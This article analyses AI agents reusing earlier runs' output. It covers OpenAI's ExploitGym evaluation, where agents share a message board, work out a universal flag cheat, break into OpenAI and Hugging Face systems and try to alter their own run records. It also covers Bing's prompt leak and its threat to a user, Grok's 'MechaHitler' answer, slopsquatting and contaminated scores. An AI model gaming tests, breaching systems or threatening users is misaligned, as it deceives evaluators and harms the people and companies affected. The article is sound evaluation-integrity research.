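The newcomer soon became one of the board's main organizers, sending hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it wrote about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. The notes helped it get started, but its large budget was probably at least as important, because managing other agents takes time.

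### How agents found the right messages

As the board grew, useful messages became harder to find. By the evening of July 9, a list of everything at the top level was 14 megabytes, far more text than an agent can read at once.

Agents often included their task's number in the names they chose, as PHASEONE10841 did, which helped them find others with the same task. For example, three agents whose names began with 23619 exchanged messages and apparently shared a task. Some agents with identical tasks formed what they called "exact task teams", either to solve the task or to cheat on it.

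Similar tasks could also cause confusion. One agent asked another for its attack, thinking it would work on the first agent's task. The second agent replied that its task involved a flaw in a different program, but offered to review the first agent's work. An attack on one program might be useless against another, and an agent had to understand the work before it could tell whether it applied.

Some agents also created mailboxes, folders in which others could leave messages for them. An agent created the first on the evening of July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later, one of the 23619 agents created its own, apparently without having seen the first, and both of the others left messages in it. Later, a different agent looked at another agent's mailbox, reasoned that it would adopt "this new convention" (in the investigators' paraphrase), and created its own. Without the chains of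 thought, all the later mailboxes would have looked like copies of the first.

Agents could also come across their own messages without recognizing them. Their containers sometimes reset, which returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. After one reset, an agent reasoned about messages it had written but did not remember sending. Some agents protected themselves from this problem by storing backups of their notes on the board.

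Nothing on the board proved who had written a message. On July 13, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and caused an unwanted action. Agents then began adding cryptographic signatures, codes that let a reader check whether two messages come from the same writer. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. At least one reader seems to have trusted a signature without checking it. Even a valid signature would not have shown that a message was correct. For example, PHASEONE10841 was the actual writer of the notes that explained the scorer incorrectly.

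### Who took part

From July 8 to July 13, about 1,200 agents used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents made up about 6 percent of all runs if there were 20,000 runs, and less if there were more. Agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000 of the messages, and asked questions or made requests in about 19,000. They also posted more than 5,000 files, many of them split into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

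About 700 of the agents later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of them were instances of the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public, though it ran here with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI searched for transcripts from agents that had encountered the board and found 1,074 from the internal model and 122, or about 10 percent, from GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the attack was smaller, so its agents were apparently less likely to move on from the board to the attack. They may have been more cautious or just had less time. The board connected two different models, and OpenAI reports that a GPT-5.6 agent used material it had found there.

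OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from the 22 percent that no model had ever solved. If OpenAI counted each task once, the agents discussed at most about 15 of the 700 tasks that some model had solved.

An agent with an unsolvable task has more reason to look for help. It also has more time to find the board, because an agent that solves its task submits the flag and stops. The 93 percent figure does not separate these two effects.

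OpenAI's data on reasoning effort provide limited evidence. OpenAI gave agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above those in its public products, and agents with higher limits were more likely to take part. If agents with different limits had similar tasks, this difference cannot come from agents choosing to work longer on hard tasks, because OpenAI set the limits. But more time to search probably made an agent more likely to find the board, whatever its reasons for searching.

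### A correct answer that agents were afraid to use

At first, agents on the board mostly worked together on genuine solutions, although even this broke the intended isolation. Meanwhile, others worked out how the test generated its flags. Within an hour of the first message, one agent had suggested a general method, and another later confirmed it by comparing a calculated flag with one it had captured. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. After that, any agent that knew the method could produce the expected answer to any task, including the impossible ones.

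OpenAI's scorer would have accepted these answers because it checked only whether the flag was correct. An agent could have passed every task it was given without attacking anything. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected OpenAI to use the published test's judge, which would have read their transcripts, found no genuine attack and failed them.

Agents described an agent as "poisoned" once its transcript contained the calculated flag, because they thought a judge would hold this against it even if it later found a legitimate solution. To protect newcomers, some agents warned them not to look at the flag for their own task, whereas in most cases of reuse an agent gains from finding the answer.

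By July 10, most messages were about making the scorer accept answers that agents had not earned. Agents broke into systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their own runs. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had discovered a general way to bypass a judge by July 13, but OpenAI was not using one.

It is harder to say how much the calculated flags changed the scores, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine what agents submitted at the end of their runs. Shortly before submitting, one agent put its confidence in the calculated flag at over 90 percent and abandoned a riskier experiment. It probably meant to submit that flag, but the report does not confirm this.

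Many agents may never have submitted anything, because a large group of them stopped at the same moment early on July 12. The investigators think an outside process probably ended these runs.

If agents had submitted calculated flags for the impossible tasks, the scorer would have marked them correct, and those tasks would not have counted as unsolved. But OpenAI counted 198 tasks as unsolved, including most of the tasks discussed on the board. Either agents rarely submitted these flags, or OpenAI left the affected runs out of its count.

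The agents' mistake may therefore have partly protected the score. If they had known how OpenAI's scorer worked, they could have submitted the calculated flags on July 9, and the results would have shown a large improvement in hacking ability. OpenAI would have had to read the transcripts to discover that the agents had not attacked the software.

A judge would probably have caught this cheat, since a run in which the agent calculated the flag contains no successful attack on the program. It might not have detected that an agent had carried out a real attack with another agent's help. Wang and colleagues designed their judge to check which flaw an agent used, and an agent could use the right flaw by following instructions from the board.

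OpenAI's scorer could have inflated results even without a message board. In the published tests, GPT-5.5 would have scored 23 percent instead of 13 percent if every correct flag had counted.

### The search for other models' transcripts

The attack on Hugging Face resulted partly from an attempt to read records of earlier runs by another company's model. At about 8:00 UTC on July 9, shortly before the newcomer contacted it, PHASEONE10841 found a Hugging Face listing for a dataset of transcripts from GLM-5, a Chinese model. The transcripts came from CyberGym, an older test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The dataset's owner had to approve each request for access, so PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had a suitable account.

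Other agents took up the search the next day. Some requested access to private datasets, and a few requests succeeded. Others received no answer or found datasets they could not request access to. Agents then turned to the attack, and hundreds of them eventually took part.

The transcripts were unlikely to contain the complete attacks the agents needed. CyberGym agents have to produce an input that triggers a flaw, which ExploitGym agents are given at the start. GLM-5.1, a related model, solved only four of the 898 tasks in the published ExploitGym results. The transcripts might still have included useful details about how the software behaved.

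One agent that helped lead the attack knew that another had already searched the GLM-5 material for its task and found nothing. It thought other models' transcripts might still be worth having: "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration." That reasoning is sensible, and it means agents would still have something to look for if an evaluator withheld only the successful transcripts.

Accounts differ on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. In its first statement in July, OpenAI said that the models believed the site might host ExploitGym solutions and that they searched for secret information they could use to cheat. METR and Redwood Research, which conducted the independent investigation, later told Forlini that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

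The investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new arrivals. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or transcripts, so many showed interest in both. When the models had to choose a main motive, they chose the scorer for about 60 percent of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30 percent. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since a transcript might also show how an earlier run was scored. The evidence supports the investigators' view that the scorer was the more common motive, but OpenAI's original explanation was at least partly right.

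Agents obtained private CyberGym files, including one of 731 megabytes. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents found little that would help them trick the scorer, and this contributed to the decline in activity on July 12. The sudden end of many runs that morning was probably the larger cause.

### What later agents found

The board still held messages after most of its first users had stopped. Wijk and colleagues report that a later group of agents rediscovered it after July 13 and adopted the practice of signing messages. The researchers did not study this group, because its activity fell outside the period OpenAI had asked them to examine.

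OpenAI describes a more serious case from July 19, in a separate evaluation. Agents running a different internal model found login material and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. The model belonged to the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, but had its own final stages of training. These agents are unlikely to have arrived at the same result independently, because the access depended on secret material that the earlier agents had obtained. The earlier agents may not have left this material for anyone else to use, and some had probably stopped running days before.

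The next day, OpenAI disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used to communicate. One of them held nearly all known messages from July 7 to 13. The other 310 suggest that agents had tried leaving messages in many places, even if few of them had many readers.

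## Deployed systems that find their own earlier output

The agents in OpenAI's package store were being trained or tested, but deployed products can also retrieve a language model's earlier output. A chatbot with web search may find posts and news articles about its own past answers, and a coding agent may load an instruction file that a model wrote and follow a mistake in it. The output usually reaches the later system because people post the chatbot's answers online or copy the instruction files from one project to another.

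### Bing's chatbot and its leaked instructions

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. Each conversation began with a long set of hidden instructions, which referred to the chatbot by its codename, Sydney. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posed as an OpenAI developer, got the chatbot to print the instructions, and published them on Twitter. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduces the text and notes that others obtained almost the same text by different methods. Microsoft later confirmed the instructions were genuine.

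A few days after the leak, Marvin von Hagen asked the chatbot what it knew and thought about him, and whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. The chatbot searched for the student's name and for "Bing Chat". It replied that von Hagen had 503 Twitter followers and had "recently tweeted about my document". It called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and said that protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him.

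Output from one conversation had therefore reached another through a tweet and a search engine. The chatbot almost certainly learned of the leak from its searches, because its built-in knowledge ended in 2021, according to the leaked instructions, and von Hagen's question did not mention the tweet.

The searches do not explain the whole reply. The chatbot already had the rules in its hidden instructions, so it could have taken the phrase "confidential and permanent" from there or from the published copy. The searches added that a particular person had extracted and published the rules. The question probably contributed to the threatening tone, since it weighed the rules against von Hagen's safety.

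Other conversations from the same month are harder to interpret. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) mentions that the writer Ben Thompson got Bing to vow revenge on a German student who had uncovered some of its programming, a description that fits von Hagen. Thompson may have steered the chatbot towards that reply. An Associated Press story on NBC DFW reports that, in a long conversation with the agency, the chatbot complained about past news coverage of its mistakes, denied the mistakes and threatened to expose the reporter for spreading falsehoods. The coverage was too recent to be in the chatbot's training data, so the chatbot must have learned of it from a search or from the reporter.

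The chatbot could not look up old conversations directly. When a user asked whether it remembered their previous session, it said that it stored all its conversations and offered to recall that one, but produced only an empty box. It could still find a past conversation if somebody had written about it online, but people had mostly published its strangest or most embarrassing answers.

Microsoft attributed the chatbot's hostile tone to long conversations, which it said could confuse the model, and limited each conversation to five turns. The limit would probably not have prevented the reply to von Hagen, which opened with "Hello, this is Bing". Under its hidden instructions, the chatbot was to introduce itself with "This is Bing" only at the start of a conversation, which suggests that the reply came before the limit would have applied.

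A month later, output from one company's chatbot reached another's. Willison (2023) described in March how Bing, when asked whether Google had shut down its chatbot Bard, answered that it had. Bing cited a news article about a tweet that showed Bard giving the same answer. Bard had based its answer on a joke about a shutdown in a comment on the forum Hacker News.

### Grok's surname

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it began calling itself "MechaHitler", as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that an update on the night of July 7 had accidentally restored old instructions on how Grok should interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16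 hours before X temporarily disabled the chatbot, and xAI then removed the old code.

By then, the name had spread widely online. On July 13, a user named Riley Goodside posted an answer from Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month. When asked for its surname, it replied only "Hitler", according to Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025).

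xAI explained the answer two days later, in a statement that Willison (2025) quotes. Grok has no surname, so when a user asked for one, it searched the internet. The search turned up a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and Grok answered from that. The answer was not an exact copy, since Grok apparently treated the second half of a nickname as a family name.

Only xAI could fully check its explanation, because Grok's one-word answer did not show what it had searched for. But the timing supports the explanation, since only five days passed between the posts and Goodside's example, which is very little time for the posts to enter a new model's training data. The original posts may also have come from an earlier version of Grok than the one that found them.

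xAI disclosed a related problem in the same statement. When a user asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could agree with them. In both cases, a question about Grok itself had no answer in the conversation or the model's instructions, so the model looked for one online. For most questions, a search also brings up sources that have nothing to do with the chatbot. For a question about the chatbot, much of what people have written concerns its own past answers, especially the notorious ones.

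To fix both problems, xAI changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes a new line telling Grok to draw its responses from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

This line suits the second problem better than the first, because a model can form a view on a political question by analysis but can't work out its surname that way. A line stating that Grok has no surname would have been more direct, and xAI may have added something like it, since it mentioned changes to several prompts. The new line also leaves Grok free to search, so it can work only if the model recognizes which statements come from "past Grok". That is easy with an article about MechaHitler but harder with text copied from Grok without attribution.

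### Package names that do not exist

Language models that write code often recommend packages to install, and some of these packages do not exist. If different runs produce the same made-up name, an attacker can register that name for a malicious package, a technique called slopsquatting.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, measured how often this happens. The researchers gave 16 models two sets of programming tasks. One set came from questions on the programming help site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other from descriptions of popular packages. They tested all 16 models on Python and 14 on JavaScript, which produced 576,000 code samples.

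The researchers collected package names from the install commands in each sample. They also asked the model which packages its code needed, and separately which packages the task required. They compared the names with lists of every package in PyPI, the main registry for Python, and npm, the main one for JavaScript. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 440,445 (19.7 percent) were for packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different names among them. Commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they recommended, and open-source models invented 21.7 percent.

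To see whether the names recurred, the researchers took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The results fell mostly at the two extremes:

| Times the same name came back in ten repeats | Share of invented names (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39 |
| Once | 3 |
| Two to nine times | 15 |
| All ten | 43 |

If each name had a 50 percent chance of appearing in any given run, only about one in a thousand would appear in all ten. So some prompts produce the same invented name almost every time, while others produce one by chance. The models invented slightly more packages when Spracklen and colleagues prevented them from choosing less probable words, so an invented name can evidently be a model's most probable answer.

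None of these runs could read another's output, so the repeats came from the models themselves. An invented name may be a focal point, so two agents could use the same nonexistent package without one copying the other. The test was narrow, though. It covered only four models writing Python, and it repeated identical prompts, while two programmers would rarely phrase a request in exactly the same way.

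Different models agreed less often, and 81 percent of the invented names in the 2024 study were each invented by only one model. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same tasks to five newer models in April 2026 and found that between 3.6 and 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, which made up about 5 percent of the distinct invented names but about 42 percent of all mentions of nonexistent packages. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same misleading names from tutorials, or extended the same naming conventions too far.

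Models also invent names for skills, which are folders of instructions that a coding agent can load for a particular kind of job. In *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated its most common invented skill name an average of 7.8 times out of 10.

### How one invented name spread through GitHub

An invented name is lost when the run ends unless somebody saves it. A skill can preserve the name for a long time. The skill's main file, SKILL.md, is a text file that often includes commands for the agent to run.

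On October 17, 2025, a programmer added 47 such skills to a public GitHub project in a single update. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen, 2026) reports that a language model had written them and that nobody appeared to have reviewed them. At least two of the skills told agents to modernize code by running react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. The model had apparently blended the names of two real tools that do similar work, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

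Other people then copied the project. By January 2026, Eriksen had found the name in 237 GitHub repositories and traced all of them to the October update. About 100 were forks, complete copies of the project, that kept the file in the same place. One user had put the skill into more than 30 repositories. Someone had translated it into Japanese, and another copy used a different command to run the same nonexistent package.

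The number 237 is therefore weak evidence of how often models invent this name. The model may have invented it only once, or twice in one batch, and people made the other copies. The number is also weak evidence of use, because forking a project copies every file in it, including those the person never opens.

The react-codeshift command tells npm to download the package and run it. This would have failed until January 14, when Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name with a harmless placeholder and began counting downloads. The package got about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen says a new package that nobody wants typically gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and services that copy the registry, and then none. Eriksen concluded that the later downloads came from agents following the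 skill.

That is plausible, since the skill was written for agents, but 12 downloads are not much evidence. A download count does not show who or what made the request. Eriksen acknowledges that people would also approve the installation when prompted, so some of the 12 may have come from programmers running the command by hand. Aikido's *npx confusion unclaimed package names* suggests that automated build systems or individual developers could explain repeated downloads of another unclaimed package. It also describes a package's 83 total downloads as probably all noise. The react-codeshift package had about 86 downloads over those six days, so the case for agents depends on the timing of the last 12.

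An agent that requested the package before January 14 would have received an error and could have looked for a real tool instead. After that, the same request succeeded, so checking whether a package exists protects an agent only until somebody registers the name. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* found that coding agents that check package names invent fewer of them but still invent some.

Such mistakes are hard to correct in skills because correcting the original does not correct its copies. *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) describes how people reuse skills by copying and editing the files, without version numbers or any record of where a copy came from. *Skill Constellations* (2026) counted 1.6 million distinct skills in about 260,000 repositories and found that half of all SKILL.md files on GitHub were exact copies of another file. It attributes their spread mainly to people copying whole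 catalogs of skills, as happened with react-codeshift.

### Whether the later instance knew whose output it was reading

Bing's chatbot identified the published text as its own, calling it "my document", and both the tweet and the chatbot's hidden instructions gave it reason to do so. Recognizing the text did not make the chatbot more careful, and it treated the leak as an attack on itself, even though a different instance had printed the document in a conversation it had no memory of.

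It is less clear whether Grok recognized that the name came from its own earlier posts. It could have, since anything that explained the meme would have mentioned Grok, but xAI did not say in its statement whether it did. If so, the answer may even have seemed more reliable, because what Grok had called itself looks like good evidence of its name. On BrowseComp, by contrast, an agent recognized other agents' search queries on shop websites and apparently did not treat them as evidence.

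An agent that loaded the react-codeshift skill had much less information for judging the file. It looked like ordinary documentation, and the agent received it as instructions to follow rather than a claim to assess. The agent may also have been reading a different model's output, since Eriksen does not identify the model that wrote the skills and many kinds of agent can load them.

The evidence is mixed on whether the agent might still have noticed that the name was wrong. In the 2024 study, three of four models could tell real packages from invented ones more than 75 percent of the time, even when the names came from their own output. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, a model that had to verify skill names accepted invented ones almost as often as real ones, and its 51 percent accuracy was no better than guessing. An invented name that is plausible enough for one model to generate may also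 be plausible enough for a related model to accept.

Whether the package exists and who controls it matter more to the programmer than who wrote the file. An agent could know that a model wrote the skill and still install a malicious package, and a person could have made the same naming mistake.

### How often this happens

Nobody has published how often either kind of product retrieves its own earlier output. The Bing and Grok cases became known because the answers were shocking and users shared them. If a chatbot found its own wrong date for a concert on somebody's blog and repeated it, probably nobody would notice. Microsoft and xAI could estimate this from their search logs by checking how often the pages a chatbot reads quote its earlier answers.

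Spracklen et al. and Churilov counted invented names in code from models that could not look anything up. Churilov notes that agents with search might avoid these mistakes altogether. *Skill Constellations* counted copies of skills. None of these counts measures how many skills contain a name that a model invented, how often coding agents load those skills, or how often they then run the command that contains the name.

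Attackers do not seem to register most of the names. Churilov found that somebody had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. Churilov had accidentally published the list of 104 names that all five models invented, but only one was among the 25. The study could reliably have detected only a rise in the registration rate from about 1 percent to more than 10 percent, so it cannot rule out a moderate effect of publication.

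A fairly simple experiment would separate agents that copy the package name from agents that invent it again. Researchers could give agents a job that calls for the react-codeshift skill, with and without the skill installed, and count how often they request the package. To learn how often this happens in practice, they would need the registry's records of requests for nonexistent packages, ideally with information about the software that sent each request.

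## What reused output does to a measured score

Evaluators use a test score to estimate what an agent can do, so it matters whether the agent copied an answer or worked it out. By contrast, a malicious package causes a programmer the same problem whether the coding agent that installed it copied the package's name or invented it. Reused output can make the score a less reliable estimate in four ways.

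The score can credit an agent with a skill it didn't use. One agent was supposed to look up a figure for Nevada in public statistics, but it submitted a figure that another run had left on DSEWiki. Its answer showed that it could find a wiki page, not that it could do the lookup.

Reused output can also make later runs easier than earlier ones. The Nevada question became easier once the answer was on the wiki, so an average over runs from before and after that point does not describe the agent's ability in either period.

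Runs that share an answer are no longer independent, so the usual formulas make the average look more precise than it is.

One leak can affect several models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated computer networks. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and artifacts, and later agents found and used them. AISI wanted to compare a new network with an existing one, so help that reached some runs but not others could have distorted the comparison.

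### How a pass rate can rise while ability stays the same

A simple model of one task shows how quickly scores can drift. Let p be the chance that a run solves the task unaided, w the chance that such a run leaves a usable trace, and d the chance that a later run finds any given trace. An earlier run then helps a later one with chance pwd. Run t has t − 1 runs before it, so the chance that none of them helps is (1 − pwd)^(t−1). Run t passes if it solves the task unaided, or if it fails to but finds a trace:

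P(t) = p + (1 − p)[1 − (1 − pwd)^(t−1)]

Take the invented values p = 0.2, w = 0.5 and d = 0.02. Any one earlier run helps a later one only once in 500 times, but the effect builds up:

| Run | Chance that this run passes (%) | Expected average of all runs so far (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 27 | 24 |
| 100 | 34 | 27 |
| 500 | 71 | 49 |

The agent's unaided score stays at 20 percent throughout, but an evaluator who stops after 50 runs will report about half the score of one who continues to 500.

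The model assumes that runs happen one after another and that traces are correct, permanent and equally easy to find. It also assumes that every run that finds a trace passes, and that only runs that solve the task unaided leave one. The last assumption may not have held on DSEWiki, where an agent that may have copied the Nevada figure posted it again. If copying runs left traces as often as solving runs, the chance of passing at run 500 would be about 97 percent instead of 71 percent. Deleting traces would slow the rise. If each trace lasted for only the next 100 runs, the chance would level off at about 35 percent.

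Shared material can also lower scores. A wrong answer can mislead a run that would have found the right one. On the ExploitGym message board, Wijk and colleagues found agents that volunteered to take down their own target programs in experiments meant to help the others. Such an agent would almost certainly fail its own task if the experiment didn't work. Probably few of them lost a point this way, since most had tasks that no model had ever solved.

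At first, the increase is roughly p(1 − p)wd(t − 1), so it is largest for tasks that the agent solves about half the time. It is zero for tasks the agent always solves, because there is no room for improvement, and for tasks it never solves, because there are no correct traces to retrieve. The model does not cover a method that works on every task, such as the one ExploitGym agents found for calculating flags.

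Drift can also make two equally good models score differently. Suppose the invented values are the same, and an evaluator gives the task to one model 100 times and then to the other 100 times, using the same store. The first would average about 27 percent and the second about 41 percent. The standard error of this difference, by the usual formula, is less than 7 points, so many researchers would conclude that the second model was better.

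### Error bars that are too narrow

With 100 independent runs of a task that an agent passes half the time, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Now suppose that any two runs have a correlation of r. This could happen if an early run sometimes leaves a clear note that helps most of the later runs, and sometimes leaves nothing. The variance of the average is then 1 + (n − 1)r times as large, so n runs are worth only

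n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. For 100 runs and an invented correlation of 0.05, it is about 17. The standard error rises from 5 to about 12 points, and a 95 percent interval widens from about ±10 to ±24 points. More runs would hardly help, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 here.

Researchers have measured the effect of correlated answers in ordinary tests, where the correlation doesn't come from agents reading each other's work. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. Accounting for this tripled the standard error, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions.

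Miller's method, clustered standard errors, groups related results and assumes that different groups are independent. It can handle repeated attempts at one question if a trace helps only with that question. A trace containing a general method, like the one for calculating flags, would make all the groups dependent on each other. If every run shares one store, there is only one group, and Miller's formula gives a meaningless standard error of almost zero. An evaluator could instead divide the runs into, say, ten batches with separate stores and measure how much the batch averages differ.

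Many published error bars are probably too narrow even without reuse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was used. They therefore recommend several independent runs per task. This is good advice in a clean environment, but in a shared store the extra runs have more traces to find, and the average can move further from the agent's real ability.

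Correlation between runs also distorts measures of reliability. Some evaluators report pass^k, the chance that all of k independent attempts succeed. An agent that passes half the time should have a pass^2 of 25 percent. If its runs always passed or failed together, its measured pass^2 would be 50 percent, and the agent would look more consistent than it is. Its pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, would fall from 75 to 50 percent.

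Wider error bars do not correct the average. In the drift example, the agent can solve the task 20 percent of the time, but after 500 runs an interval of the right width would still be centered near 49 percent.

### Whether finding an answer should count

Finding existing work is arguably a real skill that users want. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug is usually happy to get a fix that the software's developers have already published and tested. OpenAI acknowledges that finding shortcuts is often desirable, which makes it hard to decide what to penalize in training. CAISI notes that giving an agent full internet access is sometimes the most realistic way to measure the best it can do.

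Whether a copied fix should count toward a score depends on what the evaluator claims to measure. It is a fair success if the claim is that an agent with web access can get known bugs fixed, but it is no evidence that the agent can fix bugs nobody has fixed before. In Cursor's audit, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 14 points lower on SWE-bench Pro without most of its access to published fixes. The lower score is better evidence of its ability to fix previously unfixed bugs, though the higher score is reasonable evidence that it can get known bugs fixed with web access.

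OpenAI says it wanted to learn from ExploitGym whether a model could find a way to exploit the flaw itself, "rather than obtain the answer through some other route." By that standard, a flag calculated with another agent's method should not count.

The case is less clear for tests of search. Han and colleagues argue that tests such as Humanity's Last Exam were not designed to measure search, and they recommend BrowseComp instead. An agent that finds a leaked BrowseComp answer has searched well, but an earlier run's answer is online only because an evaluator has already asked the same question, perhaps thousands of times. Most people who need an agent to find something obscure will have a question that no agent has answered before, so success with leaked answers is weak evidence of how well the agent will serve them.

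A company whose agents handle similar requests every day may instead want them to learn from each other's notes, in which case it should measure the improvement from one run to the next. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) recommends treating such a connected series of runs as one unit. The rise from 20 to 71 percent in the drift example would then be a result to report.

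Evaluators could settle much of the dispute by reporting two scores, one from runs that start with an empty shared store and one from runs that start with earlier runs' files in the store. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, uses a similar design for web search, comparing results with and without it and reporting the difference as its effect.

A safety test would benefit from scoring agents both in isolation and as a connected group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the ExploitGym agents together reached some milestones that similarly capable agents probably could not have reached alone, even if they ran for a very long time. Testing only isolated agents would therefore underestimate what a group can do. If the agents were secretly connected, their score would overestimate what one agent can do alone.

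### Blocked sites and frozen copies of the web

Blocking websites takes little effort and can remove a known leak. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell. They still recommend several kinds of filter because copies remain on other sites. Their date filter was also imperfect because it relied on page information that is sometimes missing.

Restricting an agent to approved sources can prevent leaked answers on one test but not on another. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* tested Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. The paper found no leaked answers to 100 questions from MedQA. The leakage rate was 78 percent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in PubMed. Some of this leakage may be legitimate research, since a doctor with the same question would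 want to read the paper it came from.

CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. In its hacking tests, agents can install packages and visit an approved list of sites. These restrictions also take away some legitimate help. CAISI had seen agents consult software documentation and use FactorDB, a database of factored numbers, for cryptography puzzles. Runs can also still reach each other through package installation, as OpenAI discovered, unless agents have read-only access to the package store.

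A frozen copy of the web gives every agent the same material and keeps out anything that later runs post. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe the work of building one in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported the answer. The model found no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the researchers could not download all the pages for another 137. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the rest and looking for missing evidence. The final test has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, many of which only look relevant.

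The 436 lost questions may include many of the most obscure ones, which would make the frozen test easier than the original. But the frozen test allows comparisons that are hard to make on the live web. On the same documents, GPT-5 scored 55.9 percent with a traditional keyword search and 70.1 percent with a newer search method. On the live web, an evaluator could mistake such a difference between search tools for a difference between models. Newer collections are much larger, and *CORE* (2026) uses one version of the test with about 553 million documents.

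*OWE-Bench* provides the best evidence that a date-limited copy can keep out newer material. Its search service returned none of 1,100 items created after their cutoff dates. In a broader check, 3 of 300 searches for research papers and 1 of 300 for software libraries returned content that was too new or that the researchers could not date.

The researchers also had a model forecast 150 events whose outcomes were already known. Using the frozen copy, it did about as well as prices on the betting site Polymarket had at the time. With an ordinary filter on publication dates, it did clearly better than the market, presumably because pages with old dates contained newer information. A date filter on the live web is therefore a poor substitute for a frozen copy. But a frozen copy excludes only later material, so it would still contain any answers that earlier runs had posted before it was made.

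Old copies also become less realistic. *LiveWeb-IE* (2026) compared saved web pages from the early 2010s with their live versions in November 2025, using only pages whose correct value had not changed. Systems that extract information from web pages scored 8 to 17 percent lower on the live versions. The comparison covered only 100 pages. It also spanned more than ten years, so a copy from last year would probably be much closer to the live web.

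### A fresh store for each run

An evaluator can stop runs from exchanging files by giving each one its own storage. Casheekar and Tangirala tested this with scripted actions instead of live agents. Run A sent a service a request to save a value and then ended, but the service sometimes saved it after a short delay. Run B started with fresh task files and set its own value in the service. When both runs used the same storage, A's late write replaced B's value and made B fail in all 150 pairs with a delay. This never happened when each run had separate storage, or when the researchers waited for A's write to finish, then restored and checked the service before starting B.

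The experiment shows how a reset can fail if it comes too early, but not how often this happens in real tests, because the researchers chose the delays. They also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent tests. Eight of the tests clearly described how they reset or deliberately kept data between runs, but only three gave clear evidence that runs were separate enough to count individually.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found both good and bad practice in public evaluation software. In the scoring setup for SWE-bench Pro, two attempts at the same task shared a workspace, so one could overwrite the other's files. The retail part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, created separate data for each trial.

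Replacing a shared store from time to time is not enough. Agents started a new message board two days after OpenAI rebuilt its package store, because many runs still shared the new one. They could not have started the board there if each run had its own store. Separate stores use more computing and slow down setup, since each run may have to download the same packages again. They also would not have prevented the posts on DSEWiki, which the agents reached through the internet.

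### New questions and solvable tasks

New questions have no published answers at first, but answers can appear online later. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* found leaks even in recent medical tests, mainly through research papers, sites that host datasets, and forums. The paper recommends keeping questions private or generating them automatically, but outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes.

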